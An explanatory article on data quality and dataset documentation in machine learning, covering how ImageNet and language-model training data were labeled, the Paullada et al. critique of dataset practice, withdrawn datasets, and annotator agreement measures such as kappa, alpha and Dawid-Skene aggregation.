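# Data quality and dataset documentation in machine learning

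## What is a labeled dataset, and how is one made?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build software that distinguishes cats from dogs, a programmer collects photographs of both, records which animal each one shows, and runs a training procedure that adjusts a model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) until its outputs match the record. A labeled dataset is a collection like this one, in which every input has a recorded output. The recorded output is the *target label*, and the person, simple program or other model that assigns it is an *annotator*. Researchers also use labeled datasets to test models. They withhold the labels, run the model on the inputs and count how many outputs match the labels.

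Both uses depend on the labels being right and on the examples resembling whatever the model will meet later. Researchers who study data quality examine how well a dataset meets those two conditions. Dataset documentation is a written record of where the examples came from, who labeled them, and what instructions the labelers were given. Many papers call target labels "gold" or "ground truth". Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) avoid those terms in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how the field collects and uses data, because the labels are training targets that are "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality".

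### Task, dataset, benchmark, capability

The survey takes its basic vocabulary from *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), where the linguist David Schlangen set it out for language processing. A *task* is a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs. One can describe a task intensionally, by stating the relation in words (the output is a transcript of the speech in the input), or extensionally, by listing pairs of inputs and outputs. A *dataset* is such a list.

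Getting from the description to the list takes some work because the description usually relies on notions like "translation" that nobody has defined formally. Entailment, for example, is the question of whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers can't do much with an instruction to classify entailment relations, so the dataset's makers instead ask whether sentence B could normally also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. That is a slightly different question, and whatever the rewording loses or adds affects the labels.

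Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset, which means checking that each pair is correct under the task description, from validating it, which means arguing that the pairs together represent the task. A set of accurate captions for photographs of giraffes passes verification, but it is a poor sample of image description in general. A worse problem would arise if, in a set of true-or-false statements about pictures, all the statements that mention giraffes were true and all the others were false. A model could then score perfectly without access to the pictures. The word "giraffe" would be a *spurious cue*, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of the task.

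A *benchmark* is a dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The answers scored as correct are its *answer key*. Paullada and colleagues give two reasons for caring about a benchmark score. First, the task may be useful in itself, as transcription is. The benchmark is then sound if the task matches the real use and the data resembles what the system will meet there. Second, the task may stand in for a *capability*, some ability typical of people, such as reading comprehension. This second kind of claim needs more argument, because success has to depend on an ability that one can define apart from the test and that carries over to other tasks. Schlangen remarks that it is trivially correct to say a task involves the capability to do that task. A useful claim, such as that the task requires working out a sentence's syntax, could turn out to be false.

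Dataset makers divide their examples into separate sets because a model tested on the examples it trained on could score well by memorizing them. The model learns from the *training set*, its developers compare versions of it on a *validation set*, and the final score comes from a *test set* kept apart from both. In the language benchmarks Schlangen discussed, the training and test sets came from the same collection effort. A good score on those benchmarks showed that an algorithm could learn the dataset, but not necessarily that a system had the ability being tested.

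### How ImageNet was built

ImageNet, the best-known labeled dataset in computer vision, began as an attempt to illustrate most English nouns with photographs (Deng, Dong and colleagues, *ImageNet*, 2009). By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The organizers of an annual competition used part of it to make a benchmark of 1,000 categories, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built it. People who say "ImageNet" typically mean the 2012 edition of this benchmark, as explained in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

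**Choosing categories and a source.** The makers of a recognition dataset must choose which concepts to include before they collect any images. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) lists this choice as the first step in the ImageNet pipeline. ImageNet took its concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy. The benchmark's organizers picked 1,000 of these concepts, none of which is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. In 2012 they replaced 90 of them with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Almost anyone can recognize a dog, but telling 120 breeds apart is much harder, so this decision did much to determine the quality of the labels before labeling began.

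**Sampling.** Deng and colleagues collected the images from web search engines. For each concept they searched for its synonyms, then added words from the parent concept ("whippet", "whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about 10% of image search results were accurate at the time. To get 500 to 1,000 clean images per concept, they gathered an average of more than 10,000 candidates for each, after removing duplicates.

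Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, checked the candidate images. Each worker saw the definition of one concept, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and selected those that contained the object. The team wanted variety, so it encouraged workers to accept an image regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects shown.

The search query supplied the label, and the workers could only confirm or reject it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace several systematic faults to this design. The workers did not know what the other categories were, so someone checking images for one breed of terrier, unaware that the dataset has 24 of them, had little reason to reject a similar breed. When an image shows several objects that could be labeled, its label depends on which query retrieved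 it. More than a fifth of the images that Tsipras and colleagues studied contain objects from at least two ImageNet categories, but the benchmark allows only one label per image.

Better instructions would have helped, though probably no one could have written them in advance. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the 50,000 validation images. They first asked for every visible object, but some objects were a few dozen pixels across and recognizable only from context, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team changed the rule to objects that stand out at first viewing, then revised the guidelines further to handle toy guns and faces in mirrors. They conclude that annotators discover the gaps in a guideline only by using it.

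Workers disagree, so a dataset maker needs a rule for aggregating several judgments into one label. For ImageNet, Deng and colleagues had at least ten people vote on an initial sample of images for each concept. From those votes they estimated the probability that an image showed the concept, given any combination of yes and no votes. Two yes votes with no dissent gave a probability of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", and three unanimous votes raised the latter to 0.90. For the remaining images, they collected votes until the estimate passed a preset threshold. Paullada and colleagues recount a later attempt to rebuild ImageNet by the documented method, in which different agreement thresholds produced very different datasets.

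Some datasets have a separate filtering step that removes duplicates, personal information or unusable items. In ImageNet, the annotators' vote also served as the filter, and images that failed it were dropped. ImageNet's creators, Russakovsky and colleagues, then checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, or 99.7% precision. Volkov and colleagues, using trained annotators and revised category definitions, judge about 12% of the validation labels incorrect.

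The organizers took the 1,281,167 training images directly from the existing database. They collected new images by the same procedure for validation and testing, then randomly assigned 50,000 to the validation set and 100,000 to the test set. When data is split at random, any quirk of the collection method is likely to appear in every part, so a model that exploits the quirk does not score lower on the test.

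Random division also works badly when examples come in clusters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI. They split their data by user so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Overlap between separately built datasets is another hazard. When Deng and colleagues tested recognition methods on animal pictures from an older collection, Caltech256, they removed from the test about 20 images per category that ImageNet also contained.

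The organizers published the training images with labels and the test images without them. Entrants sent their predictions to a server, which scored them. Once a benchmark is released, correcting it means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. According to Volkov and colleagues, most researchers still use the 2012 labels.

### Labels in language models

Language models train mostly on ordinary text without labels, but several things take the place of labels at successive stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is entirely public, so readers can inspect every stage.

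The first and largest stage of training uses a *pretraining corpus*, which for Olmo 3 has up to 5.9 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The model learns to predict each token from those before it, so the text supplies the right answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, treats a document as a dataset in which every token is a label for the context before it. If a page contains "2+2=5", one token is mislabeled, but its neighbors are still good labels. The team therefore left most of its roughly 10 trillion tokens of model-written text unverified and removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless loops. This reasoning is most convincing for isolated errors and less so for proofs, where an early mistake can carry through everything after it.

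Here filtering replaces much of the labeling that annotators did for ImageNet. For *K2-Horizon*, models labeled 7.75 billion web documents by quality tier, using three sets of automatic quality scores. Each document's most favorable score decided its tier.

After pretraining, a language model learns to imitate example answers. Each label is a complete response to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The corresponding set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 has about 2.3 million examples, and other language models wrote most of the answers.

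In a preference pair, the label records which of two answers is better. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked the model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs for their Olmo 3 reasoning model without comparing the answers. They took one answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and one from a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and always marked the large model's answer as preferred. As with ImageNet, the label comes from the way the item was obtained, and it is wrong whenever the small model gives the better answer. Training on these pairs still improved Olmo 3, whereas further training on the large model's answers alone made it worse.

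The last kind of label is a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a checking program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For mathematics, Olmo 3's checker compares the final answer with a reference answer. For open-ended chat, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer. For rewards that depend on a reference answer, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes errors in the reference answer from errors the checker makes when judging whether the model's answer matches it.

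For programming problems, the tests serve as the answer key. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the reward for each attempt is the fraction of tests it passes, so a program that passes two tests out of three earns 2/3. A program that passes every test may still be incorrect, because the tests cover only some inputs. The tests may also be faulty. For several of its sources, the Olmo 3 team had models write both a solution and the tests for it. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests it had failed, which meant treating the solution as correct and those tests as wrong.

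Keeping training and test data apart is also harder at this scale. Crawlers collect web pages that quote benchmark questions, so test questions or answers can end up in a model's training data. This is called *contamination*. The *K2-Horizon* team searched its corpus for runs of eight tokens shared with benchmark items, extended and scored each match, and removed 88,625 documents that matched closely. This kind of search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

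### Common flaws

The table gives one example of each flaw that recurs in the literature on data quality.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | A photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge (Volkov and colleagues) |
| Ambiguous question | Is a toy gun a gun? (Volkov and colleagues) |
| Missing valid answer | A picture of a desk with a keyboard and a phone has the single label "computer mouse" (Volkov and colleagues) |
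| Spurious cue | Markings specific to a hospital let a model predict pneumonia from chest X-rays (Paullada and colleagues) |
| Duplicate | Passages in a question-and-answer collection repeat web text already in the corpus (*K2-Horizon*) |
| Contamination | 66,296 training documents match questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark (*K2-Horizon*) |
| Unrepresentative sample | Object-recognition images come overwhelmingly from Western countries (Paullada and colleagues) |
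| Undocumented origin | Makers of face datasets often leave out how annotators assigned gender and race (Paullada and colleagues) |

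## What did Paullada and her co-authors criticize?

Paullada and her four co-authors, who worked at the University of Washington, Google Research and the Mozilla Foundation, first circulated their survey in December 2020 and published a journal version in November 2021. They gathered criticism that others had published and ran no experiments. They arranged the criticism in three parts: how people design datasets, how they inspect and repair them, and how the field uses and shares them.

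Some of this criticism was old. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, wrote that researchers measured accuracy on a standard collection of datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes him in support of the same complaint. Paullada and colleagues combined this complaint with a newer concern for the people whom the data depicts or describes. Their survey claims both that careless data work harms people and that it yields models that are worse than their scores suggest. They call the two concerns intertwined, but a study that supports one claim is often irrelevant to the other.

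### What goes into a dataset

WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, includes insulting words for people. In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen reported that ImageNet contained photographs of people filed under racial slurs and other derogatory phrases, and a large portion of the dataset was later removed in response. Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu then audited several image collections that used WordNet's categories. In *Large image datasets* (2020), they reported, among other things, pornographic images of women who had not consented to the images' use. MIT withdrew one of the collections, TinyImages, which hundreds of published papers had used. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), also credits the audit with leading ImageNet's curators to blur the faces in their photographs and another group to build PASS, a vision dataset with no people in it.

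This is strong evidence of harm, since anyone could check the labels against the pictures, and the curators acted on what the auditors found. But it isn't much evidence about accuracy, because a slur attached to someone's photograph has no obvious effect on how well a model distinguishes a whippet from a greyhound.

Paullada and colleagues cite studies showing that people with darker skin are underrepresented in datasets of faces and in those used to train self-driving cars to detect pedestrians. A model that has seen few examples of a group will probably make more mistakes on it, and those mistakes can harm the group's members. However, the survey's main evidence about performance comes from experiments on spurious cues, in which models did well even after researchers removed essential parts of the questions. These experiments show that some scores overstate models' ability, but they don't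 show that anyone was harmed.

Paullada and her co-authors trace many of these faults to what Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru call *laissez-faire* collection, taking data in bulk with little thought about where it came from or whom it might affect. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) contrast this with how archivists work. Archivists start with a mission statement that defines what the archive collects and a more specific policy on where to look. They then appraise each group of documents for rarity and authenticity. Finally, they go through the material folder by folder and may discard private or irrelevant items. Several people take part and record their decisions.

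Jo and Gebru apply the comparison to WebText, the training data for OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected its 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts that had at least three net upvotes. According to a 2013 survey, Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru draft a mission statement that would have made this limitation plain. They also propose a companion dataset of American English from people who write little online, which staff could gather from community archives and oral-history interviews. Jo and Gebru argue by analogy and did not build the companion dataset, so their paper can't show whether a model trained on it would perform better or treat anyone more fairly.

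### Tasks that a dataset makes look solvable

In the survey's most ambitious argument, Paullada and colleagues use Schlangen's terms to argue that some tasks can be described even though no list of input-output pairs could ever satisfy the description, often because the underlying theory is unsound. Someone can still collect inputs, label them and train a model that beats a baseline on the test set by relying on spurious cues. The score then makes the task look learnable and the theory seem more credible.

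Their main example is the attempt to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues audited a model trained on pictures from dating profiles and found that it had learned stereotypical choices of grooming and self-expression. Those choices vary between places and groups, so the model's success doesn't support the idea that orientation can be read from the face itself. A second example is GermEval Task 1, a 2020 shared task whose organizers asked for systems that could use short German texts written by students to reproduce a ranking of those students by IQ scores and grades.

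The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the authors draw. The audit shows that one model succeeded for reasons unrelated to the theory, and that a good score would not mean what it seems to mean. It does not rule out a dataset that could express the task. Whether a short text carries any information about its writer's test scores is also an empirical question, and the answer might be "a little".

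Part of the objection is moral. Paullada and colleagues repeat the advice of Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and co-workers to ask whether a task should be solved before asking whether it can be. This objection applies even if the models work, because a program that reliably detected sexual orientation from a photograph would be more dangerous to gay people than an unreliable one that mostly detected hairstyles.

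### Inspection and repair

In the second part of their survey, Paullada and her co-authors acknowledge that inspecting datasets uncovers real faults. The artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in MIT's "Moments in Time" video dataset and found footage of violence, assault and death. Volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages checked text collections scraped from the web and found several full of mistranslations and passages labeled as the wrong language. But people can't read or watch everything in a very large dataset, so researchers have written programs that look for suspicious examples or filter out those that a model can answer by using a shortcut.

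The survey's own evidence on this is mixed. In one study it cites, models trained on filtered data did better on data unlike their training set. In another, removing spurious cues lowered accuracy. Repair can also fail outright. VQA-CP rearranges a benchmark of questions about pictures to try to defeat models that rely on superficial patterns, but later researchers found that randomly generated answers could score well on it.

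More basically, Paullada and colleagues argue that cleaning up existing data helps only if the dataset represents a well-designed task. In making lemonade, they write, "we must ensure the lemons are not ill-gotten or poorly formed". This is plainly right for the dating-profile pictures. Even with every wrong label corrected, the model could still learn grooming cues. Removing those cues would not make the theory less doubtful or address consent.

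The reply applies only to badly posed tasks, and Paullada and her co-authors give examples of these without estimating how common they are. For a reasonable task, such as recognizing a pier in a photograph, correcting a wrong label fixes the problem.

### The culture of dataset use

The third part of the survey is about habits and incentives. Paullada and her co-authors mainly argue that researchers pursue benchmark scores and treat data as raw material, detached from the people and purposes it came from. They also discuss copyright and annotators' working conditions.

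In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research (2021) studied how practitioners treat data. They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, farming and credit. The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and took place between May and July 2020. Of the participants, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The team looked for *data cascades*, their term for problems in data that compound and cause damage later, often after a system is in use. The team found that 92% of the participants had experienced at least one data cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

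The interviewers traced the cascades to four causes:

| Cause | Share of participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions that the training data did not reflect | 54.7% | Weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching sites from records that omit most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers forget to reset a GPS app, which then records hourly instead of every five minutes |
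| Poor documentation between organizations | 20.8% | A medical robotics team loses four months of data |

Some of these failures came from data that was too clean. Models for detecting eye disease, trained on images without noise, failed in use when the pictures had small specks of dust on them. For this reason, a few developers added noisy images to their training sets. In these projects, good data meant data that resembled the conditions of use, which is the standard Paullada and colleagues apply to benchmarks.

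The study connects the two kinds of claim better than most of the work in the survey, because a patient may go blind if a model misses an eye disease. Its percentages need caution, though, because they are based on what participants reported about their own projects. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. They judge most cascades avoidable, but they didn't compare teams that handled data carefully with teams that didn't, so the interviews alone can't show how many cascades more careful teams would have avoided.

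### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Once a dataset is public, its makers can do little to control it. In 2014 researchers at Duke University recorded people on campus with eight cameras and later released the footage as DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people from one camera to the next. The people in it had not consented. The team also broke the terms of the university's ethics review by filming outdoors and releasing the footage without protections. After critical reports in 2019, the team took the dataset down, in June according to the survey. Carlo Tomasi, one of its makers, apologized in a letter, writing that he had recorded the footage to study motion and had never worked on facial recognition. By then, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), researchers in several countries had downloaded it to test software that matches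 images of the same pedestrian across cameras.

In a 2020 post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton counted at least 135 papers that used the footage and came out after its withdrawal. At least 116 of them relied on derived datasets, such as a set of pedestrian images cropped from the video. For a larger study, *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), they examined 946 papers citing any of three face and person datasets. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing DukeMTMC or its derivatives, they found 73 uses in papers published in 2020. They could no longer find the original DukeMTMC dataset, but its images were still available through two derived datasets. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset withdrawn in the same year as DukeMTMC, remained available in its original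 form.

Peng and colleagues put part of the blame on how the makers withdrew the data. Microsoft told a journalist only that the research challenge was over, and Duke's apology never appeared in an official channel, so researchers who had copies might not know why the data was withdrawn. Publishers can also discourage the use of withdrawn data. In 2020, an ethics panel at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommended that no accepted paper use DukeMTMC, and the reviewer in charge accepted one paper on the condition that it remove its DukeMTMC results. One argument against deleting data is that critics need access to study it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of a dataset of Boston house prices, which stays public for reproducibility and the study of social bias, though its keepers discourage any other use.

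The Princeton counts are good evidence that withdrawing a dataset doesn't stop people from using it. They don't show what happened to the people who were filmed, but the objection about consent doesn't depend on that. DukeMTMC may still have been a good test of tracking software.

### Concentration on a few datasets

A flaw in a dataset matters more if most researchers rely on the same few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this reliance using records from Papers With Code, a website that listed papers with the datasets they used. Their analysis of concentration covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks.

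For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average difference in number of uses across all pairs of datasets used for the task, divided by twice the mean number of uses per dataset. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if one accounted for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

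Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks, especially in vision. Such datasets made up 71.9% of uses in the median vision task and 27.4% in the median language task. Across the collection, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses.

Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a benchmark needs attention before anyone can establish what it measures, and some data is available only to a few institutions. Their figures show how far a flaw could spread, but not that popular datasets are more flawed than neglected ones, and popular datasets may well get more scrutiny.

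Researchers in other fields also rely on few datasets, according to more recent counts. In neuromorphic research, which models hardware and sensors on the nervous system, *LAND* (2026) finds that the median paper over ten years cites almost exactly one dataset. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviews 204 papers that analyze data about students. Of the 172 datasets in those papers, 67.4% came from earlier publications. A few recurred, though two of the popular ones appeared in only six papers each.

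### Objections

In a 2021 survey, Paullada and colleagues wrote that the field had "mythologized" the benefits of scale for the generality of its systems. This criticism has held up poorly. Large, loosely curated datasets produced the most capable models, and GPT-2's successors, which were trained on far more web text, became far more general. Their abilities would be hard to explain if indiscriminate collection harmed performance as much as the survey implies.

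Still, even "loosely curated" corpora involve some selection. WebText relied on the votes of Reddit users and a list of blocked forums, and developers now use other models to sort web pages by quality. It is therefore unclear how much of the success of large corpora came from size and how much from selection. That success also doesn't answer the claims about harm. The survey cites work by Nicholas Carlini and co-workers, who got large language models to reproduce personal information from their training data, and making a model more capable doesn't help the people whose details it reveals.

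Cost is a harder problem for the critics. Paullada and colleagues concede that careful datasets will take more time, money and effort, but call this a small burden given the human lives at stake. Jo and Gebru point out that full-time staff, record-keeping and planned collection all become expensive at the size machine learning requires. They suggest that institutions share the expense through consortia, as libraries do, but note that library consortia have produced their own bureaucracy and power struggles. They also acknowledge that selective collection gives curators power over what a dataset contains. Expensive standards could worsen the concentration that Koch and colleagues describe, since rich institutions can meet them most easily. Koch and colleagues therefore ask for funding to help poorer institutions build datasets, and for more credit for the work.

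The survey is also selective. Paullada and her co-authors concentrate on computer vision and language processing, and they don't explain how they searched for papers or which ones they left out. Their cases show that certain failures happen, but not how often. The choice of cases also favors data that outsiders can inspect. Birhane and Prabhu acknowledge this in *Large image datasets*, where they credit ImageNet's curators with continuing to improve the dataset and note that outsiders can at least examine it, unlike collections kept secret. A company's private dataset could be much worse and never appear in such a survey.

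The field studies partly make up for this because they provide counts, and the interviews also cover medicine and agriculture. However, they are not fully independent of the survey. Emily Denton and Alex Hanna co-wrote both the survey and the study of concentration, and most of the interviewers worked for the same company as they did. This matters less for the concentration figures because Koch and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

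## How is annotation quality measured, and what if annotators disagree?

Dataset makers rarely know the right label for every example, so they judge annotation quality indirectly, by supervising the labeling and by comparing the labels that different people give to the same example. Agreement between annotators is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Two annotators may disagree because one was careless, because the instructions have a gap, or because both read the example properly and hold different views about it.

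### Guidelines, pilots and control questions

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) gathers the practices that textbooks and experienced projects recommend. A project starts with a set of labels and *guidelines*, the instructions for deciding which label applies. Guidelines for complex tasks can run to many pages, while those for crowdworkers often fit on the annotation screen. In a *pilot round*, a small team labels a sample, preferably one with many difficult cases, and revises the guidelines wherever people get stuck. The annotators who will do the main work should then try the guidelines too, since experts may rely on knowledge that the guidelines leave out. After that, annotators work in batches, and the dataset's makers check each batch before the next one starts.

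*Control questions* are examples whose answers the dataset's makers already know, mixed in with the rest. An annotator who misses too many gets more training or leaves the project. This catches people who click at random, but control questions with obvious answers reveal little about how someone handles hard cases. In *repeated labeling*, several people label the same example independently. The makers can then measure agreement and correct individual mistakes by majority vote, though a fixed budget will cover fewer examples.

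To find out how many projects do any of this, Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labeled or written the examples. The table gives the share of those papers that mention each practice.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between annotators | 52% |
| A separate validation step | 41% |
| A pilot study | 22% |
| Training the annotators | 18% |
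| Estimating the final error rate | 18% |
| Control questions | 9% |

Klie and colleagues rated about 30% of the papers subpar, meaning that the dataset makers reported either no quality control or only that they combined several labels. Some makers may have done more than they reported. But all the papers came from leading conferences and journals, so less prominent datasets are probably worse. Only one author rated the papers, so it is unknown whether a second rater would have agreed. The team also did not test whether the recommended practices produce better labels, though they cite a meta-study by Petra Bayerl and Karsten Paul that found higher agreement among annotators with more intensive training.

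The papers that estimated an error rate usually inspected too few examples, with a median of 200. Finding 12 errors in 200 examples gives an estimate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 examples. One case they cite is TACRED, a dataset of relations mentioned in text. Its makers estimated an error rate of 6.7% from 300 examples, but researchers who later inspected the whole dataset put it at 23.9%. A random sample of 300 would rarely be that far off, so the two teams probably also had different standards for what counts as an error.

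### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label the same 100 comments as toxic or harmless.

| | B: toxic | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 20 | 10 |
| **A: harmless** | 5 | 65 |

Annotators A and B agree on 85 of 100 comments, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Some of this agreement would occur even if neither read the comments. A labels 30% of them toxic and B labels 25% toxic. If they labeled comments at random at those rates, both would say "toxic" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both would say "harmless" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so they would agree 60% of the time.

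*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 85% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, their chance-corrected agreement is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

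*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha differs from kappa mainly in that it pools everyone's labels instead of using each annotator's own rates. A and B together gave 55 toxic and 145 harmless labels. Two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ with probability 2 × 55 × 145 / (200 × 199), or about 0.401, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.401 = 0.626.

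Kappa and alpha are nearly identical here, but alpha also works with more than two annotators, missing labels, and disagreements of different sizes. On a five-point toxicity scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Someone has to decide how much worse, and Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that different reasonable choices give different alphas for the same labels.

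Now suppose toxic comments are rare. A and B both mark 2 comments toxic and 83 harmless, and their disagreements on the other 15 split 10 to 5 as before. Raw agreement is still 0.85, but kappa and alpha both drop to about 0.13. A now calls 12% of the comments toxic and B calls 7% toxic, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.827. Raw agreement exceeds chance by only 0.023, out of a possible 0.173.

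In the first table, A flagged 30 comments as toxic and B flagged 20 of those. In the second, A flagged 12 and B flagged 2 of those. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa mostly reflects how well annotators agree on that label. They consider this right because an annotator who labels every comment harmless will agree with others and usually be correct, even if they can't recognize a toxic one.

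Some statisticians consider the drop a defect. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Kilem Gwet objects that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if annotators had assigned every one at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. Gwet's alternative, AC1, changes much less as one category becomes dominant, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*.

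Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, raters who scored the form of summaries gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Yet weighted kappa, which counts larger differences more heavily, was −0.11. Nearly all the scores fell in one category, so there was little chance to see whether the raters could tell a good summary from a bad one, and a higher coefficient would not have changed that. Such a low kappa is a useful warning when the purpose is to find rare cases, as with toxic comments.

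There is no accepted threshold for good agreement. On Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale, the first example's 0.625 counts as "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff regards labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Artstein and Poesio call choosing a threshold "little more than a black art". In the papers that Klie and colleagues read, most alphas were below 0.67. About half the papers that reported agreement gave a figure without interpreting it, and some others described values under 0.3 as reasonable.

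High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since annotators can make the same mistake, as ImageNet's workers could with similar breeds of terrier. In a later chapter, Artstein warns that one overall coefficient can hide the source of a problem, such as one confusing label or unusual annotator. Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a model can learn from the data. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which models learned well from very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but learned poorly even from labels with high agreement if they did.

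### Turning several labels into one

The simplest way to combine annotators' labels is a *majority vote*. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. In Klie and colleagues' sample of labeling projects, 34% reported using a majority vote, and 46% did not clearly report how they chose the final label.

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, which is a mistake if some are much more accurate than others. Suppose that toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and that one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 labels a comment toxic while two with an accuracy of 0.6 each label it harmless. If the comment is toxic, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the comment is toxic is therefore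 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though the majority labeled it harmless.

This calculation requires knowing how accurate each annotator is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which deals with errors in patient records, shows how to estimate that accuracy without any known answers. The model gives each annotator a table of error rates, with one row for each true label, because an annotator may catch nearly every toxic comment but also flag many harmless ones.

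1. Give every comment a starting probability of being toxic, usually from the votes. With two toxic votes out of three, it starts at 0.67.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each annotator's error rates. If they add up to 20 over all the comments, and to 16 over the comments that one annotator flagged, that annotator catches an estimated 80% of toxic comments. Estimate the overall share of toxic comments in the same way.
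3. Use the new rates to recalculate each comment's probability, as in the example with three annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The Dawid-Skene model gives more weight to annotators who often match the consensus, which in turn shifts the consensus. This works well when a few experts are working among many people who answer at random. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) explains that the random answers outweigh the experts' answers in a majority vote, but the model can identify the experts. The same paper describes a case where the model does worse than a majority vote. If some annotators are expert in only one kind of item, the model may give extra weight to their labels on every kind.

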